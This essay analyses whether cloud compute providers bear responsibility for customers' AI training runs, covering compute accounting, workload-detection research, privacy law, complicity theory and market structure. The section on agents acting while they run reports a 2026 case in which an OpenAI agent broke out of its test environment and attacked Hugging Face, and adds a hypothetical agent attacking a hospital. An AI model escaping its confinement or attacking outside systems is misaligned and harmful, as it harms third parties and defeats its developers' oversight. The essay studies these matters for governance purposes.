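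The closest comparison with rented computing is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Its manufacturer isn't there and doesn't see the order. Before the new policy, the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warned that existing rules did not adequately address this risk. Under the new policy, a covered machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified.

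A government could require similar screening on rented clusters, but examining the customer's program and data would bring back the privacy problem and still might not reveal what the model could do. The enforcer role that Heim and colleagues proposed is more workable, because the machine would check whether a job has permission, whereas a synthesizer checks a job's content.

Compute providers have a practical advantage over sellers of DNA synthesizers because they keep their machines and could apply a new rule to all of them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in the same *Science* report that the DNA policy applies only to newly sold synthesizers, so the many older machines in laboratories could still be misused.

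#### Print shops and photocopiers

A print shop can read whatever it prints. No general American rule requires it to check every manuscript for dangerous instructions, although a shop that knowingly helps with a crime can be liable like anyone else. A shop that prints 5,000 copies of a chemistry textbook has made a lasting, dual-use product, and most people would think it absurd to blame the shop if one reader used the book to make a bomb.

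Asking who operates the machine is more useful than asking whether it changes the input or leaves a lasting product. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), television and film companies sued Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programs on equipment in Cablevision's own buildings. A federal appeals court held that the customer who ordered a recording, not Cablevision, made the copy. The court compared Cablevision to a shop owner who lets customers use a photocopier, and distinguished this from a shop whose employees make copies on request.

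A customer who starts a training run on a rented cluster is much like the Cablevision customer. The machine is in the provider's building, but it automatically carries out the customer's commands. The case supports the reply that the customer makes the change, but the court was deciding only who had directly made the copies. The companies hadn't claimed that Cablevision was liable for helping its customers infringe.

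| Maker | What it can read | Who runs the machine | What it must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip foundry | sometimes not even the design file | the foundry | the customer, the process and the transistor count |
| DNA synthesis company | the whole sequence | the company | customers and orders, if it supplies federally funded buyers |
| Maker of a benchtop synthesizer | normally nothing | the customer | the machine must get jobs screened, if sold to such buyers |
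| Print shop | the whole text | the shop | nothing in general |
| IaaS provider | normally not the program or data | the customer, on the provider's premises | no general federal scheme, though export rules apply to some customers |

Every business in the table helps to make a lasting product, but their duties differ, so the duties don't depend on whether the maker changes its input or leaves something lasting. Print shops have the most readable orders but the fewest duties, because most books do little harm and a duty to read them would threaten free expression. Foundries and DNA companies have more duties because a few of their products could be very dangerous and the government has found something the companies can check. Training clusters may pose a comparable danger in a few cases, but it is harder to say what the provider should look for.

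### Work that acts on other systems while it runs

A training run can now cause harm while it is under way, although most of this debate assumes that it only produces a file and that any harm comes later. Developers train and test models as agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions on a computer. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model then writes its next command. During training, the developer's program also scores the outcome and adjusts the model's parameters. Developers try to confine these commands to an isolated environment, but a mistake can let them affect systems outside it.

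In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and other AI firms later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The incidents show that a workload can attack outsiders before anyone has released a finished model. But CNA doesn't identify whose computers the agents were running on, so its report doesn't establish that a compute provider could have prevented these attacks.

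Suppose a software company rents a cluster to train an agent that repairs faulty programs. Because of a setup mistake, the agent gets internet access and starts trying passwords on a hospital's computers. The hospital traces the traffic to the compute provider and calls to complain. The software company didn't intend the attack and may not know about it.

This case avoids several difficulties in the argument about lasting products. The harm is happening now, on machines that the provider controls, so nobody has to predict what a future owner will do with a file. No criminal stands between the provider and the hospital. The provider also has a specific complaint to investigate, and may be able to confirm the suspicious connections from its network records without reading the customer's program.

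The argument that responsibility belongs to whoever chose the act is also harder to apply, because no person chose to attack the hospital. The developer is still the obvious party to hold responsible, since it designed the agent and was supposed to confine it. But the provider may find out first, and it can act faster than a court or government agency.

The remedy can be narrow too. The provider could block the cluster's connection to the hospital, or to the whole internet, and leave the chips running. A language model that learns only from text stored next to the chips could continue training, but an agent that needed to search the web would have to wait. Either way, the customer would lose much less than if the provider closed its account.

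Monitoring for attacks still raises the privacy problem that telephone companies have. CNA notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire in December 2026, protects some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules. If Congress lets it lapse, providers may have more reason to hesitate to watch for attacks from their own machines.

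A supporter of the carriage analogy could accept a duty to block such attacks, because telephone carriers already have duties to help stop illegal robocalls. Like these attacks, an automatic dialer uses a rented service to reach people who never agreed to deal with the customer. But the supporter would find it hard to argue that a compute provider should always wait for the developer to report a problem, because some developers took a long time to disclose their agents' breakouts in 2026.

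## What a provider can know about a customer's training job

If a hospital complains that someone is using a rented cluster to attack it, the provider can look for the attack in its network records. A customer training a dangerous model may leave no such sign. Supporters of the carriage analogy argue that providers can't see what customers are doing, while Egan and Heim argue that providers already have much of the information they would need.

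Both sides are partly right, because "what the customer is doing" covers several facts. A provider might know who the customer is, how much computing it uses, what kind of job it runs, and what the resulting model can do. The provider can find out the amount of computing far more easily than the model's abilities.

### Who the customer is

According to Heim and colleagues, providers collect a good deal of information about account holders, including identity documents, bank and tax details, and login locations. Customers can fake much of this. For the few who want a cluster large enough for frontier training, Heim and colleagues suggest the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's real owners.

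A provider that has verified a customer's name can check for the warning signs that Egan and Heim listed, such as sanctions. But most developers show none of these signs, and the provider cannot tell from an ordinary software company's name whether the company is training a translation model or a tool for breaking into networks.

### How much computing it uses

A customer can give a false name, but it would struggle to fake the chip-hours on its bill. Turning those into an estimate of total computation, as Egan and Heim's threshold requires, is what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting:

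$$C = n \times t \times P \times u$$

Here *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the time in seconds, *P* is the peak number of operations a chip can perform per second, and *u* is the utilization, the fraction of that peak that the job achieves.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or 5.184 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. A utilization of 40% is a reasonable guess, since the H100s that trained Llama 3.1 405B sustained about 400 trillion. The total is then

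$$10^4 \times (5.184 \times 10^6) \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4 \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

This is a little over half the computation used to train Llama. Utilization is the least certain number. At 20% the total is about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% it is about 2.6 × 10^25.

That range is wide, but it can still settle some regulatory questions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. This customer had enough computing to pass that line at any utilization above 19.5%. It could not have reached the Biden order's 10^26 FLOP, because even at 100% utilization the total is only 5.1 × 10^25. (The H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training. That would put 10^26 just within reach, but only at a utilization of nearly 100%, which no real training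 run achieves.)

A provider's estimate of how much computation a training job uses depends on the peak speed and utilization it assumes for the chips. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach 10^26 FLOP. If each chip's peak is instead taken to be 989 trillion FLOP per second, the same cluster would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same utilization, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26. A regulator that set a threshold in FLOP would therefore also have to specify the peak and utilization that providers should use.

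A provider can improve on the estimate by measuring the machines. Chips have counters for the instructions they execute, and the flow of data to and from their memory also indicates how much work they are doing. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to a chip's output.

Even a perfect measurement would give the total computing the customer used, not the amount used for a particular model. The customer might have spent all 60 days on one model, trained 20 smaller ones, or used half the chips to serve a model it already had. The total is an upper limit on the computing that any one model received from this provider.

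### What kind of job it is

Workload classification means inferring the kind of job from outside signs, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues describe several signals a provider could use:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | whether the customer could have trained a frontier model | whether it trained anything |
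| Power use | how hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm | what the calculations are for |
| Traffic between machines | which chips are working on the same job | the content of the data they exchange |
| Traffic into and out of the cluster | whether the job seems to be serving outside users | what those users are asking |
| Readings from each chip, such as how busy its memory is | whether the pattern resembles training | what the model is learning |

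Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the internet. Six commercial providers they interviewed said that companies like theirs often already collect this kind of data to improve their services.

A provider can learn a lot about a training job from the traffic between machines without reading its contents. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a tool for engineers who maintain training platforms but, for privacy reasons, don't know how customers have set up their jobs. During training, chips exchange data only with other chips in the same job. The tool therefore records which pairs of chips communicate over about a minute and merges the pairs that have a chip in common. Each resulting group is one training job. The tool misses traffic between chips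 in the same machine, because that traffic never reaches the network switches.

#### Three tests from 2026

Distinguishing training from other work takes more evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including temperature, power and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU: 867 of training, 352 of inference (running a finished model), and 185 of other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labeled about 3% of the other work as training. It was also at least 99% accurate on ordinary jobs from a GPU model they had left out when building it.

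These jobs were much smaller than a frontier training run, which uses thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. No machine had more than eight GPUs, and the runs averaged less than three minutes. Rahman and Tajdari also assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the machine's underlying operating system. That fits most virtual servers, but a provider that rents out whole machines may need a separate way to collect the readings.

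Measuring a chip's power draw from outside is one way to tell what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models they had not used to build it.

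The most recognizable part of training was when the chip updated the model's parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp think the chip's power use dips then because it spends much of its time waiting for memory. But they arranged their training jobs so that every recording contained at least one complete update. A full-size Llama update took about six seconds, so a five-second recording could have missed that moment.

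Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an outsider could tell training from inference using the electricity meter of a whole data center. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then use less power while they exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated data centers in which one big job used most of the power. From five minutes of readings, taken twice a second, they detected at least 96% of the training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

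All of this data was simulated, because companies keep measurements from large facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues based the training half of their simulation on published measurements but had not checked the inference half against real data. Their method detects a regular rhythm, so other repetitive work can trigger it. Steps in their simulated training runs mostly lasted about 0.7 to 2 seconds, and a real run might have a slower rhythm.

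#### From a test to a working system

Software that scores high accuracy in a test can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider is running 2,000 jobs, 20 of which are training, and its software performs as well as Rahman and Tajdari's. The software would probably catch all 20, but it would also flag about 60 other jobs, so three out of four flags would be wrong. If the provider checked only its 40 largest jobs, half of them training, it would expect less than one false alarm. This is a good reason to use the bill first to find the jobs large enough to matter, and classify only those.

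The verifier role that Heim and colleagues proposed adds a safeguard, because the provider could also compare the software's result with the customer's own account of the job. They worried that even a 5% error rate might be too high for a system that reports customers to a regulator.

Customers can also try to disguise their jobs, which makes all of these methods less reliable.

Honest customers' jobs may become harder to classify too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may come to look more alike. Training an agent already mixes the two, because the model has to run to attempt the tasks it learns from. If those tasks involve using websites, the job will also communicate over the internet far more than Heim and colleagues expected a training run to.

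### What the model can do

Suppose the provider correctly works out that a named company used 10,000 H100s for 60 days on a single training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It still can't tell from this how large the model is. Training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the total is about the same for 200 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens as for 70 billion parameters and 49 trillion tokens. The size of the file that the customer downloads might narrow this down, since providers measure the data that leaves a cluster. But the provider can't tell from a file's size whether the model is good at writing poetry or at attacking computer networks.

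The developer knows what data it used and what it hoped the model would learn, but it can find out what the model can do only by giving it problems and counting how many it solves. Meta, for example, tested whether Llama 3 helped volunteers with hacking exercises. The results can change if someone later trains the model further or connects it to new tools.

The provider is in a worse position, because it has to decide whether to rent out the machines before the model exists. It would be unreasonable to blame it for not knowing something the developer couldn't have known either. This is the strongest part of the argument from ignorance, and better monitoring wouldn't weaken it.

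The amount of computing a job uses is still a sign of possible danger, though an imperfect one. A very large job is therefore a good reason for the provider to ask the developer what tests it plans to run and what it will do if the results are alarming, even if the provider couldn't answer those questions itself.

### Confidential computing

Encryption ordinarily protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network. But the computer has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever controls the machine may then be able to read it. Confidential computing addresses this risk with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides a customer's code and data from the rest of the machine, including the provider's software. Heim and colleagues note that the H100 has one, as do many processors from AMD and Intel.

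Confidential computing hides a customer's program from the provider, but not the customer's name, the number of chips, the hours or the electricity. It might also block some of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, depending on how the manufacturer designs the protected mode. Hiding the program seems to help the carriage analogy, because a provider can't police a program it can't read, but providers mostly don't read their customers' programs anyway.

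The same hardware can also let a customer prove something about its work. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model passed a safety test without handing over the model:

1. The developer loads the test program and the model weights into the protected part of the processor.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short code that would change if anyone altered it, and the program computes another for the weights.
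3. The program runs the test, and the processor signs the score and both fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The provider verifies the signature and checks that the program's fingerprint matches that of the agreed test.

The provider learns the score but never sees the weights. If the developer later releases the model, anyone can compute the released file's fingerprint to check whether the file is the model that passed.

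Engineers call this kind of proof attestation. It shows that the developer ran the test, but not that the test was good. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar approach for workload classification, in which the hardware would increase confidence that a report came from the chips it describes.

Proving that something didn't happen is harder. A developer could prove that one model was harmless without disclosing a second model trained on the same cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes an early-stage design that would address this with compute accounting. If the chips performed 2 × 10^25 operations and the developer's signed records account for 1.9 × 10^25 of them, at most 10^24 could have gone to undisclosed work.

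In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques promising but not fully tested in commercial use. Researchers had done less work on proving facts about training than about finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier.

Customers also have commercial reasons to reveal more. Canini and colleagues write that customers don't know the state of the network and providers don't know what the jobs need. They propose that customers share details such as how a job's chips communicate and how often it should save its progress, so that the provider can run it more efficiently. If customers accept this, providers will know much more about training jobs than they do now and will find it harder to plead ignorance.

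### Legal limits on looking and telling

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 has a separate category for rented computing. An "electronic communication service" lets people send and receive messages, while a "remote computing service" offers the public "computer storage or processing services". IaaS fits the definition of a remote computing service well, although a cluster that a provider builds for one developer might not count as a service to the public.

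The Act mostly limits what a provider may disclose, not what it may look at. Telephone companies may not randomly monitor calls, but the Act has no similar ban on a remote computing service reading its customers' files. It generally forbids the service from knowingly disclosing their contents to others. This protection also covers material created by processing what the customer sent, which might include model weights. The protection applies only if the provider has no authority to read the contents for purposes beyond storage and processing, so a contract that allowed broad inspection could weaken it.

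The Act treats records about a customer, such as usage figures, differently from contents. A provider may give these records to a private company but not to the government, unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Otherwise the government has to demand the records, for example with a subpoena for basic account details or a court order for fuller ones.

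This rule complicates an argument that Heim and Egan (2023) made to the Commerce Department. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* argues that controls on rented computing need not reduce privacy, because providers already collect usage data for billing. But customers may reasonably object to the government receiving data they gave the provider only for billing. A provider covered by the Act that noticed a suspicious training run probably couldn't send the customer's usage records to the department on its own initiative. It could ask for the customer's consent in the contract, or Congress could pass a law requiring the report.

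Contracts restrict a provider's access to customer data more than the Act does. According to Heim and colleagues, providers generally promise in their terms not to access customer data without permission unless they need to do so to keep the cluster working or the law compels them. Providers also keep internal records of which employees looked at customer data and who authorized it. Heim and colleagues think that a provider could collect outside signals to classify workloads without changing its policies much, as long as its terms clearly explained what it collected and why.

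A provider that says it can't look may therefore mean that it promised not to. This is a weaker excuse than being unable to look, because the provider helped to write the promise and could have reserved a right to investigate serious complaints. But it isn't an empty excuse, because customers rely on the promise when they put confidential work on these machines. (Whether a provider in this position "knows" about a customer's conduct is a separate legal question, which liability cases and export rules answer in different ways.)

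### How Microsoft learned about a customer

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit after learning from journalists about possible misuse. The case involved data storage and AI services, not a training run, but it shows that a provider can investigate a customer without reading its files.

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) published a statement about its work for Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, and had found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms of service. The statement also said that Microsoft could not see some of the ministry's work, but this referred to software on customers' own machines and to other companies' clouds, not to Microsoft's own cloud, Azure.

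On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose standard terms prohibit this use, announced a formal review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it.

Microsoft announced on September 25 (Human Rights Watch, 2025) that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had not accessed the ministry's content at any point and had looked only at its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Those records contained evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its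 use of AI services. Smith also acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

Microsoft presumably had many of these records in May, when it reported finding nothing wrong. A bill for storage in the Netherlands looks much the same whether the customer is storing payroll files or intercepted phone calls. The Guardian's report contained what Microsoft called "additional and precise allegations", which the company could check against its records.

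The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that the review ended in 2026 with the same findings as in September, and that neither Microsoft nor its lawyers examined the military's data. Microsoft therefore acted without confirming what the unit had stored. It announced a new channel for anonymous reports and stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies. The Decoder also cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. A provider's local staff may know things about a large customer that its head office doesn't.

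A compute provider could handle a complaint about a training run similarly. If a former employee accused a developer of training a model for cyberattacks, as in the earlier example, the provider could check whether the dates, number of chips and pattern of use matched the accusation, but it couldn't check what the model was for. It could quickly dismiss a competitor's claim that a startup was secretly training a frontier model if the startup had rented only eight chips. But providers may receive fewer such complaints about AI developers, because few of them attract as much attention from journalists as the Israeli military does.

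## How much the provider contributes, and whether refusal prevents anything

A compute provider that confirms a serious complaint about a training job can no longer claim it didn't know. It can still argue that renting out machines is a small part of the customer's project, or that the customer would have rented them from someone else. A telephone company can make the same arguments about a call, and it is usually right. Whether a compute provider is right may depend on the customer, because it does far more for some customers than for others.

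### Tests for contributing to a wrong

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, separate it from committing the wrong jointly, which makes every partner fully responsible, and from conduct that has no effect on the wrong, such as pardoning it years later. Their earlier book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2013), describes what makes a contribution larger or smaller. Together with what the Supreme Court considered in *Taamneh* and *Cox*, it suggests five tests for a supplier's help:

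- how essential the help is to the wrong;
- how specific it is, meaning whether the supplier adapted it to this project or sells the same thing to everyone;
- how close it is to the harm, counted in the choices and accidents that still have to happen in between;
- how easily the wrongdoer could replace it;
- whether the supplier shares the gain.

Lepora and Goodin deal with replaceability through a measure they call centrality. They consider all the ways in which the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and ask in what share of them the help is necessary:

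$$\text{centrality} = \frac{\text{total probability of the ways that need this help}}{\text{total probability of all the ways}}$$

Suppose a developer turned away by one provider has an 80% chance of finding another cluster in time. The provider's help is then necessary in 20% of cases, so its centrality is 0.2. Lepora and Goodin judge centrality by what the helper could expect beforehand. For example, a second assassin who waits in case the first one's gun jams makes a potentially essential contribution, even if the first shot kills the target.

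Blame depends on more than the size of the contribution. Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{blame} = (R \times B \times C) + (R \times S)$$

Here *B* is how bad the wrong is, *C* is the size of the contribution, and *S* is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily and knew that it was contributing to something wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely. If *R* is zero, the helper bears no blame, however vital its help was. If *S* is zero, the first term remains, so a supplier that knowingly helps a criminal is still to blame even if it only wanted the rent.

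These tests apply to carriers too. *On Complicity and Compromise* discusses a postman in Nazi Germany who delivered death sentences and plans for the Holocaust among his other mail, according to Hugo Slim's review of the book. Most carriers escape blame because they don't know what they are delivering and the sender could easily have used another route. Most compute providers escape it simply because their customers are doing nothing wrong.

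### Eight chips, a reserved cluster and a part-owned developer

Suppose that three customers are each training a model to break into banks' computers, and that in each case the provider has found out.

One customer opened an account with a credit card and rented eight chips through a website. Eight chips as fast as Meta's would need about 376 years to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run, so this customer is almost certainly modifying a model that someone else published. The provider sold a standard product at the listed price, and the customer could get the same thing elsewhere within the hour. This is close to renting someone a telephone line. Even so, the provider knows what the chips are for, and closing the account would cost it almost nothing.

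A second customer has reserved 10,000 chips for 60 days. The provider negotiated the contract and arranged the network to suit the job, and it replaces parts as they fail. This help is essential because nobody can train a model of this size without a cluster. But electricity is just as essential, and few people would call the power company an accomplice. The provider gives more specific help than the power company and deals directly with the customer, but it earns the same fee whether the model succeeds or fails.

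The third customer is an AI developer that the provider partly owns, using a cluster that the provider built for it. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three real partnerships of this general kind, between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Nothing in their findings suggests that these companies were building harmful models, but the terms show how far a provider's role can extend. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cloud companies had obtained, to varying degrees:

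- large ownership stakes in the developers, and rights to some of their revenue;
- rights to be consulted, or to receive advance notice of important decisions;
- promises that the developer would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud;
- access to the developer's models, research methods and confidential finances.

Providers also gave developers discounts, engineering support and a say in the design of new chips. In at least one partnership, employees could spend most of their time working in the other company's teams. Microsoft said in 2020 that it had built a supercomputer "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI".

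The FTC staff had company documents only up to September 2024, and no single partnership necessarily included every term. The investments have grown since then. The Decoder's *Amazon pours $33B into Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of an earlier $8 billion. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

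Amazon is more like a landlord who takes a percentage of a shop's sales than one who charges a fixed rent and has little interest in what the shop sells. Taking a percentage gives the landlord a reason to want the shop to do well, whatever it sells. Telephone companies have seldom been in that position. Ramzanali points out in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026) that during the dot-com boom, the telecommunications companies and the internet startups that used their networks were in separate sectors.

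A provider can own part of an AI developer without controlling it. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carried no votes, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Pension funds also profit from the companies they invest in, and people don't generally treat them as accomplices for that alone. A provider with a stake is harder to excuse than a pension fund because it also supplies the machines and may have engineers working on the project.

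Not every ownership tie gives the provider a share of the developer's profits. The Business Times' *Anthropic signs US$11.6 billion cloud deal with Akamai* (2026) reports that Anthropic may acquire up to 5% of Akamai, its provider. Akamai gains from the contract, but the deal as reported gives it no stake in Anthropic.

| Test | Eight chips | Reserved cluster | Part-owned developer |
|---|---|---|---|
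| Essential | many other machines would do | some large cluster is necessary | the same |
| Specific | standard product | network and repairs suit the job | machines built for the developer |
| Close to the harm | a small part in making the model | a large part in making it | closer still if the provider also sells the model |
| Replaceable | within the hour | perhaps after months | with most difficulty |
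| Shares the gain | rent only | rent only | rent and a stake in the developer |

The comparison with carrying communications works well when a customer rents eight chips, partly when it reserves a cluster, and badly when the provider owns part of the developer. If a provider that owned part of a developer knew the developer was building a tool for robbing banks, the provider would look more like a business partner in the crime than a telephone company.

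### Who else could supply the computing

Amazon had 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together they had 61%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and China's Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX, including its AI business xAI, at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. Anthropic is therefore a supplier in this market as well as a large customer.

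These figures cover every kind of cloud infrastructure, and AI services make up only about a third of the total. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, a report supported by Amazon and Microsoft, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) found that the big three seemed to be winning an even higher share of AI developers' business than of general cloud business. Meyers and Bourreau also saw room for smaller companies to grow, and some have grown quickly. Synergy estimates that neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, held 5% of the whole market in early 2026 and a much larger share of its AI segments (Computer Weekly, *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating*, 2026).

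A leading developer has many suppliers to choose from. Anthropic trains its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia (The Decoder, *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, 2026). In August 2026 it signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, which had only just launched (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026). The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* lists SpaceX and Google among Anthropic's other suppliers, and both make competing models. If any one of these companies refused to serve Anthropic, the others could probably replace much of the lost capacity eventually.

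The same contracts make it harder for other developers to replace lost computing capacity. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) puts the capacity covered by the $517 billion in agreements at 14.8 gigawatts, to be used over the coming years. A less prominent developer that loses a 10,000-chip cluster may find that other customers have already reserved the chips it needs.

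Changing providers can also mean changing chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer chips they design themselves through their own clouds, and software written for one type may not run on another. Nvidia's widely used programming system, CUDA, works only with Nvidia's chips. A developer that has adapted its training program to Amazon's chips can't simply move it to an Nvidia cluster. A single provider's refusal probably does most to stop a mid-sized developer, whose job is too large to order through a website but not large enough to make providers compete for it.

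### Spreading the run out, or owning the machines

A developer can also try to spread one training run over many sites, so that no provider sees a large cluster. This is difficult because the chips normally exchange results after every update, which for Llama 3.1 405B meant about every six seconds. A full set of changes to the model's parameters would be as large as its weights, 810 GB, and would take almost 11 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The chips would therefore spend nearly all their time waiting.

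Newer methods reduce the waiting. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many updates, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of what changed. If they exchange summaries every 500 updates, or about every 50 minutes, and compress the data to a hundredth of its size, each transfer takes six or seven seconds.

The largest published runs of this kind are small by frontier standards. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens using machines on several continents. *Covenant-72B*, a technical report from March 2026, describes what it calls the largest such run to date, in which separate participants trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only an eightieth as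 much as Llama. Splitting a run this way could therefore get around a low threshold, but even the larger of these two runs is about 200 times too small to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Large companies can spread much bigger runs over several data centers connected by fast private links, as Google did for its Gemini Ultra model in 2023. This doesn't help a customer hide, because somebody has to supply both the data centers and the links.

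A developer that owns its data centers doesn't need a provider. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud and trains its own models. If it trained a model to break into banks, it would be responsible for the whole project as its developer, but there would be no outside company that could notice the project and refuse to continue. A duty to refuse dangerous customers would depend on Google policing itself, so a government would need to supervise the developer directly, perhaps with outside inspectors.

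Few developers can afford to avoid a rule on rented machines by owning their own. Akamai expects to spend about $5.5 billion on equipment and facilities to serve Anthropic's initial contract, which gives some idea of what a developer would have to pay upfront to own similar capacity. A rule that covered only rented machines would thus restrict smaller developers but not the richest. This is a good reason to include companies that supply themselves, as Heim and colleagues do in their definition of a compute provider.

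### One refusal, or a rule for everyone

The claim that someone else would have rented out the machines is partly a prediction, and a simple model shows when it matters. Suppose *k* other providers could take the job, and each has an independent chance *a* of accepting it. If one provider refuses, the chance that the developer finds no replacement is

$$(1-a)^k$$

If the customer can turn to five other providers, and each independently has an even chance of accepting, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%. A provider that refuses will therefore lose a customer and probably won't prevent anything.

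If the law requires every provider to refuse, and each of the other five has only a 5% chance of breaking the law or missing the problem, the chance that the project stops rises to 77%. Such a law changes what the other providers do, so what they would probably do without it is not an argument against it. It also protects a careful provider from losing business to a careless one.

Foreign providers weaken the rule but don't make it useless. If the developer could also approach one provider outside the country, with a 50% chance of success, the chance of stopping the project falls from 77% to 39%. Several willing foreign providers would reduce it much further. (In reality the chances aren't independent, because providers may all react to the same news about a customer.)

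Predicting that the customer will go elsewhere also doesn't fully excuse a provider. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame whether or not their own part makes any difference. A man who drives burglars to a house can't excuse himself by saying that another driver was available. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, an easily replaced helper contributes less but still contributes. A provider that knows its customer is building a bank-robbing tool should therefore refuse, even if it expects another provider to accept the work.

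The argument is stronger when the provider only suspects misuse. If refusal would send the customer to a company that asks no questions, it may be better to keep the customer, watch the account and report what the law allows. Lepora and Goodin accept that some degree of complicity can be the best choice in a bad situation. But a provider that profits from the account has a reason to reach this conclusion too easily, so it should set a deadline for the decision and give it to someone outside sales.

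### Stopping the job and keeping the weights

By the time a telephone company cuts off a call, the listener may already have heard the message. A compute provider has longer to act, because a large training run takes weeks or months and the model is of limited use until the run is well advanced. The provider can suspend the job, investigate a complaint, and let the run continue from its last checkpoint if the complaint proves false. A mistaken suspension still costs money. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, a day's delay on 10,000 chips would waste $480,000.

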